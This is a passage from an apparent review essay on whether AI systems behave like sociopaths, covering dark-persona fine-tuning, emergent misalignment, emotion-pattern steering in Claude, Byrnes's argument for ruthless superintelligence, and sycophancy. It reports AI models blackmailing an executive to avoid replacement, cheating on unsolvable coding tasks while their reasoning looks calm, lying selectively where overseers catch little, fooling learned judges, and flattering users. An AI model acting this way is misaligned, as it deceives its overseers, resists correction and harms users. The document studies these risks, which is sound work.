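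| Narcissism | 2.65 | 3.60 | 3.69 | 3.44 |
| Psychopathy | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 3.58 |
| Affective dissonance (reversed) | 4.64 | 2.39 | 3.17 | 2.89 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.62 | 3.63 | 4.16 | 3.84 |
| Accepts harm for a greater good | 49.6% | 71.2% | 67.5% | 70.6% |
| Accepts unjustified harm | 22.3% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 50.2% |
| Selfish lies, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| Helpful truths, out of 3 | 2.41 | 2.23 | 1.81 | 2.02 |

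Affective empathy fell while cognitive empathy stayed level or rose, which fits the popular picture of a psychopath. Lulla and colleagues also emphasise that particular traits matched the human results. For example, the models trained on narcissism lied the most. That match is weak because the human result comes from the statistical model that did worse than guessing.

The training seems to have made the models broadly antisocial more than it gave them three distinct personalities. Every version scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait its training data described, and the models trained on Machiavellianism scored higher on psychopathy than the models trained on psychopathy. Scores also varied widely within each group, which suggests that the training worked much better on some models than on others.

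The change spread beyond the training items. The new questionnaires were fairly similar to those items, and training a model to disagree strongly with "I usually feel guilty when I hurt others" broadly hints at how to answer an empathy test. The dilemmas and deception scenarios were less similar, since no training item described a choice of that kind. Acceptance of unjustified harm in the dilemmas more than doubled after training on Machiavellianism, and selfish lies in the deception scenarios rose from about a third of the opportunities to just over half after training on narcissism. The models were still only choosing between written options, and none deceived a real person.

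The researchers' instructions to the models make the results harder to interpret. To stop the models from repeating the format of the training data, the researchers included a system prompt (a standing instruction) that described each one as "a research-only model trained to simulate personality profiles" and told it to reflect the traits in its behaviour. Some of the change may therefore be obedience, since a model trained on 36 cynical answers and told to emulate the profile behind them is following instructions when it lies.

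Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to other models, that they couldn't look inside the commercial ones, and that they left out the risk games because these don't work as single questions. They also report that fine-tuning made the models less useful in general and worse at following instructions, because they had adapted too closely to very short answers. This matters for the worry about manipulation, because manipulating someone over a conversation requires keeping it going, and the models had lost some of their ability to do that.

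### Cheap to induce, but not the default

The study shows that a few dozen examples can give a model an antisocial character, at least on written tests. Anyone who can fine-tune a model could do the same. OpenAI's policies removed some of the psychopathy items but did not prevent the training.

The experiment does not show that models have an antisocial character to begin with. Before fine-tuning, the models scored below the midpoint on all three dark traits, and lowest on psychopathy. The "light" versions moved in the opposite direction from the dark ones, to an average of 1.89 on the Dark Triad questionnaire. The dark versions are therefore no better evidence of what the models were really like than the light versions are.

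Lulla and colleagues speculate that safety training may suppress a psychopathic character without removing it. Crable goes further in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from their university about this line of research, and describes AI agents as "by their very nature sociopathic". Crable also quotes Lulla as saying that strongly pro-social prompts leave a model "just kind of neutral" instead of making it very empathetic. This may be because the unmodified models in the study already averaged more than 4.5 out of 5 on both affective scales, which left little room for their scores to rise.

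Even the unmodified models told about a third of the selfish lies available to them and accepted unjustified harm in more than a fifth of cases.

### When narrow training spreads

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, got a similar result to Lulla's, but with training data that described no person at all, rather than an antisocial one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none. One answer, to a request for philosophical reflections, was that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for this effect, in which training a model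 to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in many others.

The best clue to the cause comes from a control experiment in which researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and most of the broader misalignment disappeared. Someone who secretly adds security flaws to a stranger's program is probably malicious, unlike a teacher who writes them for a class. So the model may be learning what kind of character would write such code, then acting like that character in other situations.

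*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation with evidence from inside a model. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, and researchers can look for patterns in them. The researchers found that fine-tuning on each of four unrelated kinds of bad data drew on the same small group of patterns, which had existed before any fine-tuning. Blocking these patterns during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without fine-tuning it produced misaligned behaviour at rates of up to 45.4%.

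This gives Lulla's suspicion some support, since the raw material for a bad character seems to be there already. That is to be expected, because models learn from novels and film scripts with many villains. The important question is how easily training or a conversation can bring that character out.

The bad character is also less uniform than the comparison with a psychopath suggests. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misbehaviour is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions will bring it out. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes earlier findings that training on insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice makes them give directly harmful recommendations. It adds that researchers still disagree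 about why the effect spreads.

Emergent misalignment should worry companies more than Lulla's experiment, because few would train a product on a psychopathy questionnaire but any could unknowingly train one on flawed data. Lulla and colleagues cite a study in which training models on wrong answers to trivia questions led them to produce hate speech.

### What questionnaires can show

Much of the evidence in Lulla's study consists of models describing themselves. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) show how unstable such descriptions are in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*. They borrowed a method from research on people, who often adjust their answers on personality tests to get a job or a lighter sentence. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, about 1,000 everyday scenarios for each dark trait. Each scenario offered four responses, two typical of someone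 high in the trait and two typical of someone low in it.

In the baseline condition, the researchers told the models that their answers were private and that nobody would judge them. Machiavellianism was highest, narcissism lower, and psychopathy close to zero for most models. Then the researchers changed only the introduction, without telling the models how to answer. When it described the test as part of an application to work at a psychological treatment centre, most models gave less Machiavellian and less narcissistic answers, and all seven gave less psychopathic ones. When the job was to lead a restructuring that would hurt employees, most gave more Machiavellian and more narcissistic answers.

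Explicit instructions had a much larger effect. Most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points when they were told to project "a ruthless strategic profile" for the restructuring job. When told to feign severe mental impairment for a court, GPT-4.1 left between 37% and 61% of the items without a usable answer, possibly because of its safety mechanisms. Its usable answers still showed some of the largest increases.

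"Faking" implies a true score underneath, which is doubtful for a model. Even the baseline introduction is a cue, because it tells the model that honesty is safe. Popa and colleagues do not think the models intend to deceive, and treat the shifts as a measure of sensitivity to context. Their results also strengthen the suspicion that some of the change in Lulla's models came from obeying the system prompt.

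These tests also have more basic problems. Popa and colleagues cite studies in which models' scores changed with the order of the answer options, and in which models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. Empathy scores also differed between studies. Before fine-tuning, Lulla's models rated themselves higher on affective than on cognitive empathy, the reverse of what *Heartificial Intelligence* reported. Early Dark Triad scores are now mainly of historical interest because developers have long since replaced the models tested. Popa and colleagues mention one such study, a 2024 paper by Li and others that found elevated Machiavellianism and narcissism in GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

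A questionnaire can therefore show how a model presents itself under given instructions and how easily someone can change that, but not how the model will treat a user when it has something to gain. To learn that, researchers have to observe what the model does or examine its internal workings.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Anthropic's researchers chose 171 emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each one, without naming the emotion. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and worked out a characteristic pattern for each emotion.

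The patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user said he felt great after taking Tylenol for pain and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" pattern became much stronger just before the model's reply, even though the user sounded just as cheerful.

The researchers then strengthened or weakened individual patterns to see whether this changed the model's behaviour. In one fictional scenario, the model runs a company's email and reads emails showing that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without these changes, the model blackmailed him 22% of the time. This rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern and fell to zero when they strengthened the "calm" pattern. These figures come from an early, unreleased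 version of the model, because the final version too readily identified the scenario as a test.

Desperation also made the model cheat more often on programming tasks that had no honest solution. The rate rose from about 5% with the desperation pattern suppressed to about 70% with it strengthened. In some cases the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so a person reading it would have had no warning.

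Two other results bear on the comparison with a psychopath. Weakening the "nervous" pattern led to more blackmail, and the model expressed few moral reservations about it. This resembles human psychopathy, which includes low anxiety according to Popa and colleagues. Strengthening the "loving" pattern made the model more sycophantic rather than better at taking care of people. In one test, a user was frightened because he believed his paintings predicted disasters. The unaltered model suggested ways to test the belief and advised him to talk to someone about his anxiety. With "loving" strengthened, the model told him that his art was a profound gift.

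We expect a human friend's warmth to include some concern for what happens to us. But an AI could have something like affection and still fail the people it talks to.

Anthropic calls these patterns "functional emotions", meaning that they influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do in people. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think even this name goes too far. They argue that an emotion affects more than what someone says. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to act, and these changes last for a while. In their view, Claude has learned to represent the concepts of emotions, but nobody has shown that those concepts reorganise its processing in this way. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) judges the evidence similarly.

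Goldenberg and Gross have a strong case about how long an emotion lasts. Anthropic's team looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to Claude and did not find one. The patterns they did find track whichever emotion matters to the next few words, and the model uses the same ones for the user, for itself and for characters in a story. Anthropic replies that a language model can look back at earlier text whenever it needs to, so it may not have to maintain a mood as a brain does. The psychologists' case is weaker on behaviour. They say that evidence of real emotion would include changes in how likely different responses are, and the researchers produced such a change, though artificially, when they raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%.

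The claim that AI has nothing resembling affect is therefore too strong. Claude has internal states that are organised much like human emotions and can make it more or less likely to harm someone. A narrower version of step 2 is still defensible, because nobody has shown that any of these states amounts to a stable concern for the person Claude is talking to.

Anthropic suggests that developers monitor these patterns while a model is in use, so that a spike in desperation could trigger closer checks. It also warns that training a model not to express emotion could teach it to hide its internal states. Lulla and colleagues want researchers to look for the internal basis of their dark personas too. Llama 3.3 would be a good place to start, because Meta has made the model itself available to download. Researchers could check whether the training weakens patterns such as "compassionate" and "guilty",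 or mainly changes how the model describes itself.

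## Whether more capable AI would be ruthless by default

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks we can learn little from today's models about the AI he fears most. In the essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), he accepts that language models are not sociopaths by default. But he predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any person, would lie, cheat and steal whenever this served its goals, and wouldn't care whether anyone lived or died. He expects this unless someone invents a way to prevent it, which he thinks nobody has yet done.

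### Two ways to be capable

The essay is a conversation with an imaginary optimist, who objects that almost none of the minds we know are ruthless sociopaths. Byrnes agrees that it would be strange to expect ruthlessness from an object picked at random. But he argues that an AI that can build an innovative company over several years, or found a new science, is not a random object. It could never do these things by acting blindly, so something must explain how it finds the right actions, and he thinks only two explanations work in practice.

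One explanation for an AI's abilities is consequentialism, which here means that the system has goals about the future and searches for actions that will achieve them. Reinforcement learning and planning programs work this way. Programmers write a reward function, code that scores what happens, and the system looks for actions that raise the score. The other explanation is imitation, in which developers train a system to predict what a skilled person would do, and the system then does it. Byrnes holds that language models get almost all their abilities from imitation, and that they aren't ruthless by default because the people they imitate aren't.

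A system that searches for a high score has no such human pattern to follow. In a later essay, *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (Byrnes, 2026), he gives the example of a student who used simulated evolution to produce a program that played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. ("RL" is reinforcement learning, and "AGI" is artificial general intelligence.) The student wanted the program to play well, but the code rewarded winning, and the resulting program played moves so far away that its opponent crashed and it won by default.

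Byrnes expects the same to happen to moral rules. "It is bad to lie" turns into "it is bad to get caught lying", because overseers can punish only the lies they notice.

Some invented numbers show why this could get worse as AI becomes more capable. Suppose that an AI agent gains 5 points in training for a lie that works, loses 20 for a lie that its overseers catch, and gets 0 for honesty. If they catch a share *p* of its lies, each lie earns on average

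5(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 5 − 25*p*

which is above zero only if *p* is under 20%. If the overseers catch 30% of lies, an agent that lies indiscriminately loses 2.5 points each time, so it learns to be honest. But the 30% may be an average of two equally common kinds of task, one where overseers catch 55% of lies and one where they catch 5%. An agent clever enough to tell these apart can be honest in the first kind and gain 3.75 points for every lie in the second. The rules are the same for both agents, but they make the simple one honest and the clever one a selective liar.

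### Why he thinks imitation won't be enough

Byrnes argues that only consequentialism can produce superintelligence. He thinks that if language models keep relying mainly on imitation, they will never get far beyond what people have already worked out, and some other kind of AI will overtake them. If researchers do take language models much further, he thinks they will have done it by adding the full power of consequentialism. He expects the first outcome, but thinks both lead to ruthless AI by default.

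His main evidence is human history. We have the same kind of brain as people in Pleistocene Africa, yet people since then have invented science, technology and industry without anyone giving them training data. He attributes this to consequentialism in the brain.

One objection is that if people are consequentialists and most of them are not ruthless, consequentialism doesn't have to make anyone ruthless. Byrnes agrees. He thinks evolution gave us an unusual reward function, our social instincts, which makes us care about our friends for their own sake. Programmers could probably write something similar for AI, and he is trying to work out what it would be. But the human example doesn't prove that they can, because making a kind person might require a human body and a childhood in a human community.

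Byrnes's argument is less fatalistic than its title suggests, because it predicts what will happen if companies learn to build very capable consequentialist systems before anyone learns to make them care. One commenter complained that Byrnes was worrying about something that people like him had made up. Nobody has built such a system, but people are trying to. Byrnes lists several companies pursuing AI based on reinforcement learning or planning, including David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence and Yann LeCun's AMI Labs.

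### Replies from his readers

Several readers questioned whether consequentialism and imitation are the only options. One suggested that a model could think about a problem for a very long time and write down its best conclusions, which developers could then use to train the next model. Byrnes answered that the model's mistakes would go into the training data too, and over many rounds the models would get "dumber not smarter". The reader replied that a cleverer successor might notice the old mistakes.

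Byrnes rules out a third option because, if a plausible one existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. This is a fairly weak basis for a claim about all future AI. Whether a third option exists also matters less than it might seem, because companies already combine imitation and reinforcement learning in the same model.

The same reader expected developers to mix several kinds of reward, including some from equally capable AIs that check for deception. He thought this was roughly how people became kind. Our ancestors needed others to see them as good allies, and they were good at detecting pretense, so the easiest way to seem like a good friend was to be one. An AI's overseers have further advantages, since they can watch everything it does, rerun the same situation with small changes, and look at its internal activity. In the example above, they would try to raise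 the chance of catching a lie above 20% for every kind of task. If opportunities to cheat safely were rare enough, an agent might do better by not looking for them.

Byrnes doesn't think pretending is that hard. We can discuss a television character as if she were real, then talk about the actor who plays her a moment later, and he suspects that lying tires most of us because it is emotionally unpleasant, not because it is difficult. A very capable AI could also work out what its overseers were looking for. If they caught it scheming, retraining it the same way would give the same result, and training it against the detector might teach it to hide its thoughts.

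He also doesn't trust a judge that is itself a trained model, because a strong enough search will find the judge's blind spots. He cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman player of the board game Go. The program won more than 97% of its games, although training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by finding ways to make KataGo blunder, and wasn't good at Go itself.

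This is good evidence against relying on a judge that never changes. It is weaker evidence against one that developers keep retraining on the tricks it missed, where much depends on whether the judges improve as fast as the agents. The comparison with evolution supports Byrnes's argument more than his critic's. Evolution tried out reward functions on an enormous number of animals and still left some people sociopathic. Programmers must write theirs more or less by hand, because each large training run is so expensive. If a company's training went equally wrong, all its customers would get the same bad model.

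Another reply is that a callous AI would still behave well because laws and markets would give it an incentive to. Schneier similarly argues that a service doesn't have to care about us if the law holds its owner to account. Byrnes agrees that such incentives would work at first. But we usually want to know whether a partner is kind or only acting kind, because one who is only acting may betray us when they stand to gain from it. He expects AI systems to become numerous and capable enough to take over, at which point laws would no longer restrain them. Schneier's solution therefore suits a chatbot that sells hotel rooms much better than a superintelligence, because it depends on people keeping the power to enforce the law.

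### How much today's models imitate

Commenters also pointed out that companies now use far more reinforcement learning than they used to. Much of it rewards models for answers that a computer can check, such as working code or the solution to a maths problem. Byrnes replied in the summer with *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026).

Byrnes measures each method's contribution in bits, where each bit doubles the chance of success. Suppose an untrained model would solve a problem by luck once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Raising its chance to 0.1% through imitation takes about 322 doublings, and raising it from there to 90% through reinforcement learning takes only about 10 more. The numbers are made up, and Byrnes grants that the last 10 doublings make the difference between a useless product and a useful one. For actual evidence, he points partly to the notes models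 write while working on a problem, which are still mostly readable. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so a model it had thoroughly transformed might write notes that looked like gibberish.

One reader objected that some bits of information matter much more than others. Knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for takes up space but doesn't affect how a model treats people, while a change in its goals might take up very little. Byrnes broadly agreed, though he added that imitation also shapes goals. His concession is important because reinforcement learning could contribute a large part of a model's ruthlessness even if it contributes only a small part of its abilities.

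He thinks that imitation gives models some niceness and that reinforcement learning dilutes it, though he doesn't know how fast. He notes that the Bing chatbot of 2023, which learned purely by imitation, misbehaved with "a very human flavor of craziness". Some newer models instead pursue goals ruthlessly, as he would expect. If a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning has already done this, he thinks that is a bad sign for models that get much more.

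Others have drawn the opposite lesson from the same models. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* came about because the interviewer was surprised at how capable Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had become while remaining friendly. Measurement can show how often current agents cheat or attack, and the case of the software maintainers gives some of the figures.

### The new mathematics

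Byrnes's prediction depends on the premise that language models can't get far beyond human training data. That premise became harder to believe in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture that many mathematicians considered the most important unsolved problem in their field. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long. It is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers. Just that August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) mentioned only an attempt by Claude to prove the hypothesis, and described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

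Claude can't have copied the proof from people, since they had never found one. But Byrnes means something more demanding by "far beyond". He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no human input, and opening it to find new sciences built on other new sciences, as people have produced since 30,000 BC. He thinks this is impossible for language models as we know them. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, was a question people had already asked, about objects they had defined, and Lean could check an answer.

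Experts had made similar points about the results of the spring and summer. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry, but Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". *The month AI conquered math* quotes his colleague Noam Brown as saying that the company's Astra model wasn't "building new branches of mathematics". Byrnes compared learning such a result to learning a stranger's name, because a mathematician with the right background can quickly fit it into what they already know.

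The Riemann proof doesn't fit that comparison. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof may contain new ideas that nobody has noticed yet, or it may be a very long chain of familiar steps. In July, a mathematician told Fortune (2026) that he would like to be able to "tell a story" about an earlier AI result, on the Jacobian conjecture, and not just check that it was correct. Until someone can tell such a story about the Riemann proof, we can't say how far it goes beyond human concepts.

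Even if Claude goes a long way, the optimist isn't necessarily right. Lean can check a system's proofs without any human to imitate, which makes it an ideal source of reward. If Claude got this far mainly through reinforcement learning, Byrnes was wrong about how far language models could go, but his second route to superintelligence would look more likely than he thought. The dispute would then be about whether such a model had become ruthless.

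He has said what evidence would count against his view. He would "definitely" be confused by a model that learned only through reinforcement learning, with no imitation, and still wasn't psychopathic. He would "probably" be confused if reinforcement learning made a model's notes unreadable but the model still behaved decently. He would "maybe" be confused if reinforcement learning produced results that the original imitator had almost no chance of reaching, and the model remained decent. The Riemann proof could be such a result, though nobody seems to have tested how likely it was without reinforcement learning.

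When Byrnes commented on AI mathematics in the summer, he discussed only the unit distance and Jacobian results. In his November essay, he still treats language models as mostly imitators and so leaves them out of his argument, though he maintains that reinforcement learning pushes them towards ruthlessness. The autumn's mathematical results make that exclusion harder to defend, because language models have gone further than his premise suggested in fields where a computer can check the answers. The people who build them can't assume that his warning applies only to other kinds of AI.

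### Machines with something to lose

Some neuroscientists have a similar worry for a different reason. In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023) argue that research on artificial empathy has focused on recognising and displaying emotion and neglected feeling it, and that this promotes sociopathic behaviour. They want to make machines vulnerable. Like Graziano's plan for conscious machines, this would restrain AI by giving it something people have.

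The idea comes from Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, Elliott's neurologist, who are also among the paper's co-authors. *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019) starts from homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, energy and so on within safe limits. It proposes robots with soft, sensor-filled bodies that can be harmed and must regulate themselves in a similar way. Such a robot would have something at stake in what it did, and its signals of how well it was coping would work somewhat like feelings. Christov-Moore and colleagues hope that such a machine could use its own vulnerability to understand people's, and that their distress would then hold it back from hurting them.

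Tests so far have been small. *Need is all you need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) describes a program that sorted images of digits or clothes, and what it recognised could speed up or slow down its own learning. It adapted better than an ordinary program when the correct labels kept changing. This shows that vulnerability can be useful to a learner, but the program had no one to interact with, so the experiment could not test whether vulnerability leads to kindness.

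Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, came closer to testing the moral claim. They simulated agents that had to keep themselves in good condition and could help a partner. Some agents could observe the partner's condition, which is a simple form of cognitive empathy. For others, the partner's poor condition directly worsened their own, which resembles affective empathy. Only the second group learned to help. All the agents had needs of their own, so vulnerability alone wasn't enough to make them help. In these small simulated worlds, an agent that knew about its partner's distress but wasn't affected by it behaved much as the sociopath analogy predicts.

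An agent that suffers when you suffer has a reason to help you, but also a reason to avoid noticing your suffering. People who are upset by a beggar sometimes give him money and sometimes cross the street. Byrnes's argument suggests that a very capable machine would look for the easiest way to end its discomfort, which might be to disconnect the sensor that detects your suffering or to make you smile. A machine that needs energy and repairs might also resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

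If the machine's distress were real, there would also be a moral problem, because its makers would have created something that could suffer, and they might make millions of copies. In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. If the distress were only a number in a program, this problem would not arise, and Yoshida and Man's agents suggest that a number may be enough to change behaviour. But then the makers could no longer say that the machine was good because it felt something.

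### Blurring self and other

AE Studio, the company that worked with Graziano, has tried a method that needs no body. People's brains respond in partly similar ways to their own pain and to someone else's, and the company's researchers thought that a model that represented itself and others more similarly might deceive them less. They call this similarity self-other overlap. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) gave models pairs of nearly identical prompts, one about the model and the other about someone else. They then fine-tuned the models to make their internal activity on the two prompts more alike.

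In the main test, a burglar who wants to steal something valuable asks the model which room to go to, and the model has a reason to send him to the wrong one. Before the training, the smallest of three models deceived him 73.6% of the time and the other two did so every time. After it, the smallest model's rate fell to 17.2% and the other two fell to 9.3% and 2.7%, with little loss of general ability.

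These are large effects for a method that requires few resources, but the test counts it as a success when the model tells a burglar where the valuables are. Most people would lie to the burglar and think no worse of themselves. The training may have made the models honest, or it may have made it harder for them to distinguish what they want from what the burglar wants. A useful assistant has to track such differences, for instance to notice that a user doesn't know something, so further training for usefulness might undo the effect. A model that treats others as it treats itself will also treat them well only if it treats itself well, and nobody has shown that a language model cares what happens to it.

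### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made the best-known proposal of this kind at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He thinks that very intelligent AI will try to stay alive and gain control, whatever its other goals, and that we won't be able to keep it submissive. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wants developers to build something like maternal instincts into AI, so that it will still care about us when it is more powerful than we are.

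Hinton admitted that he didn't know how, technically, to make an AI care about people like a mother. Byrnes asks what the reward function would be in any such plan, since programmers don't know how to write that kind of care as code. If they rewarded the AI when people smiled, he would expect it to want smiles. Raising it lovingly wouldn't solve the problem, since some human sociopaths come from loving families. Still, the two men agree on the main point, that control will eventually fail and only real concern for people could then protect us. Hinton's analogy shows that such concern can exist between very unequal minds, but it doesn't show that anyone can engineer it.

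The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said that this goal was the wrong way to frame the problem and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. A good mother overrules her child, but an adult might not want a machine to decide when he has had enough to drink. Mothers also favour their own children, and if each company's AI cared only about its own customers, everyone else might be no safer.

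The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that empathy in general is prone to favouritism. He compares it to a spotlight, which shows us one person vividly and leaves the rest in the dark. He discusses an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues in which participants read about a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment. Those who had tried to imagine her feelings were much more likely to move her ahead of children in greater need. Bloom would prefer us to be guided by a less emotional concern for everyone's welfare. This is a good argument against copying human empathy into a machine that serves millions of people, but it does little to answer Byrnes, because a ruthless AI would also lack the kind of concern Bloom prefers.

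### A written character

Developers already write down what character a model should have and train it to behave accordingly, a method that requires neither feeling nor a new theory of instincts. Anthropic described an early version in *Claude's Character* (2024). Researchers listed traits, such as curiosity and honesty. Claude wrote messages that a user might send on subjects related to a trait, wrote several replies to each message, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the character. The researchers then used these rankings to train the model.

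Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, tried a similar method on three small models that anyone can download, using 11 different characters. When users tried to talk the models out of character, the trained characters held up better than those set up by instructions alone, and the models lost little or none of their general ability. These tests were in conversation, so they don't show what happens when a model later learns for months from rewards that favour something else.

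Byrnes and his readers disagree most directly on this point. One commenter thought it more likely than not that developers could preserve a model's good character through long further learning by repeating the character training along the way. The model would then be like an excellent scientist or entrepreneur who pursues ambitious goals but has principles about how to pursue them. The commenter argued that people often learn this way, because they choose projects that fit their values and notice when the two diverge.

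Byrnes answered that character training works because of what models learned from human writing. People who say they will be honest usually try to be, so a model that describes itself as honest tends to act honestly. If everyone who had ever written "I'm going to be honest" had gone on to lie, the same training would produce a liar. The further a model moves from human text, the less reason there is to expect that describing itself as honest will lead it to act honestly. Developers could use an older, unchanged model to judge the new model's character, but Byrnes thinks the new model would either learn to fool the judge or, if they trained it more gently to avoid this, slowly drift away from the character they wanted.

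His objection is persuasive about a system that has spent the equivalent of centuries inventing its own concepts, but weaker for the models that companies sell today, which by his own account still learn most of what they know from people. For these models, character training is the most practical of the four proposals, and it doesn't require anyone to build a machine that suffers. But developers can also train in a bad character, as with Lulla's light and dark models, and one of the 11 characters in *Open Character Training* was malevolent.

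## Chatbots that flatter, and what flattery does to users

Companies train models to give answers people like and also to fit a written description of their character, and these two aims can conflict. OpenAI's guidelines discourage sycophancy, but in April 2025 the company released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that it withdrew the update within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April. Users soon complained about its flattery, and some of the replies were dangerous. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated dizziness and hunger pangs. ChatGPT wrote them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous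 version the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, including whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

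OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before the release, and its other automated tests looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment. User approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because we don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

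GPT-4o lasted much longer than the update. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, but brought it back for paying subscribers after some of them protested. OpenAI (2026) says these subscribers had asked for more time to move their work to other models. OpenAI removed it again on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and The Decoder reports that more than 20,000 signed petitions, including one to keep the model. Outside developers could still use it in their own products.

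### How approval turns into flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically how training on people's preferences can produce flattery that nobody intended. ("RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

In a simple case, a user states a false belief and the model can either agree or correct it. Raters who compare the two replies prefer agreement with probability *w*. Developers then train the model to earn high scores, based on these comparisons, without straying too far from how it wrote before. The result is

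odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (*w* / (1 − *w*))ᵝ

where β measures how hard the training pushes for a high score.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that raters prefer agreement 60% of the time and that the model agreed 30% of the time before training. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, so the model agrees 39% of the time when β is 1, 76% when it is 5, and 96% when it is 10. Although the raters preferred agreement only mildly, choosing the correction 40% of the time, the trained model corrects users 4% of the time when β is 10.

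The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A factually accurate model that agreed only 1% of the time would agree only 7% of the time after training with β at 5. If the raters had no preference, training would not change how often the model agrees. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the score of agreeing replies just enough to stop training from increasing flattery.

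Preference training may not be the main source of flattery, though. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. On a test of social flattery, the models scored 41% to 53% after learning only to predict text, and 74% to 84% after being fine-tuned on examples of good replies, before any preference training. Across three tests of each model, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

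These results are consistent with the mathematics, which predicts when preference training will add flattery, not how much a model already has. They may not apply to GPT-4o, since OpenAI suspects that the new thumbs-up signal contributed to its flattery. Yang and colleagues argue that if flattery comes mainly from example replies, more of the blame belongs to the developers who chose the examples and less to users' tastes. OpenAI says that existing models write some of its examples, so one model could pass its flattery on to the next.

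### Measuring flattery in 11 models

Cheng, Lee and colleagues published the most prominent study of what flattery does to users, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often models approve of what users have done or plan to do. They gave three sets of messages to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. Another language model judged the replies, and the researchers calculated the share that approved, excluding replies that took no clear position.

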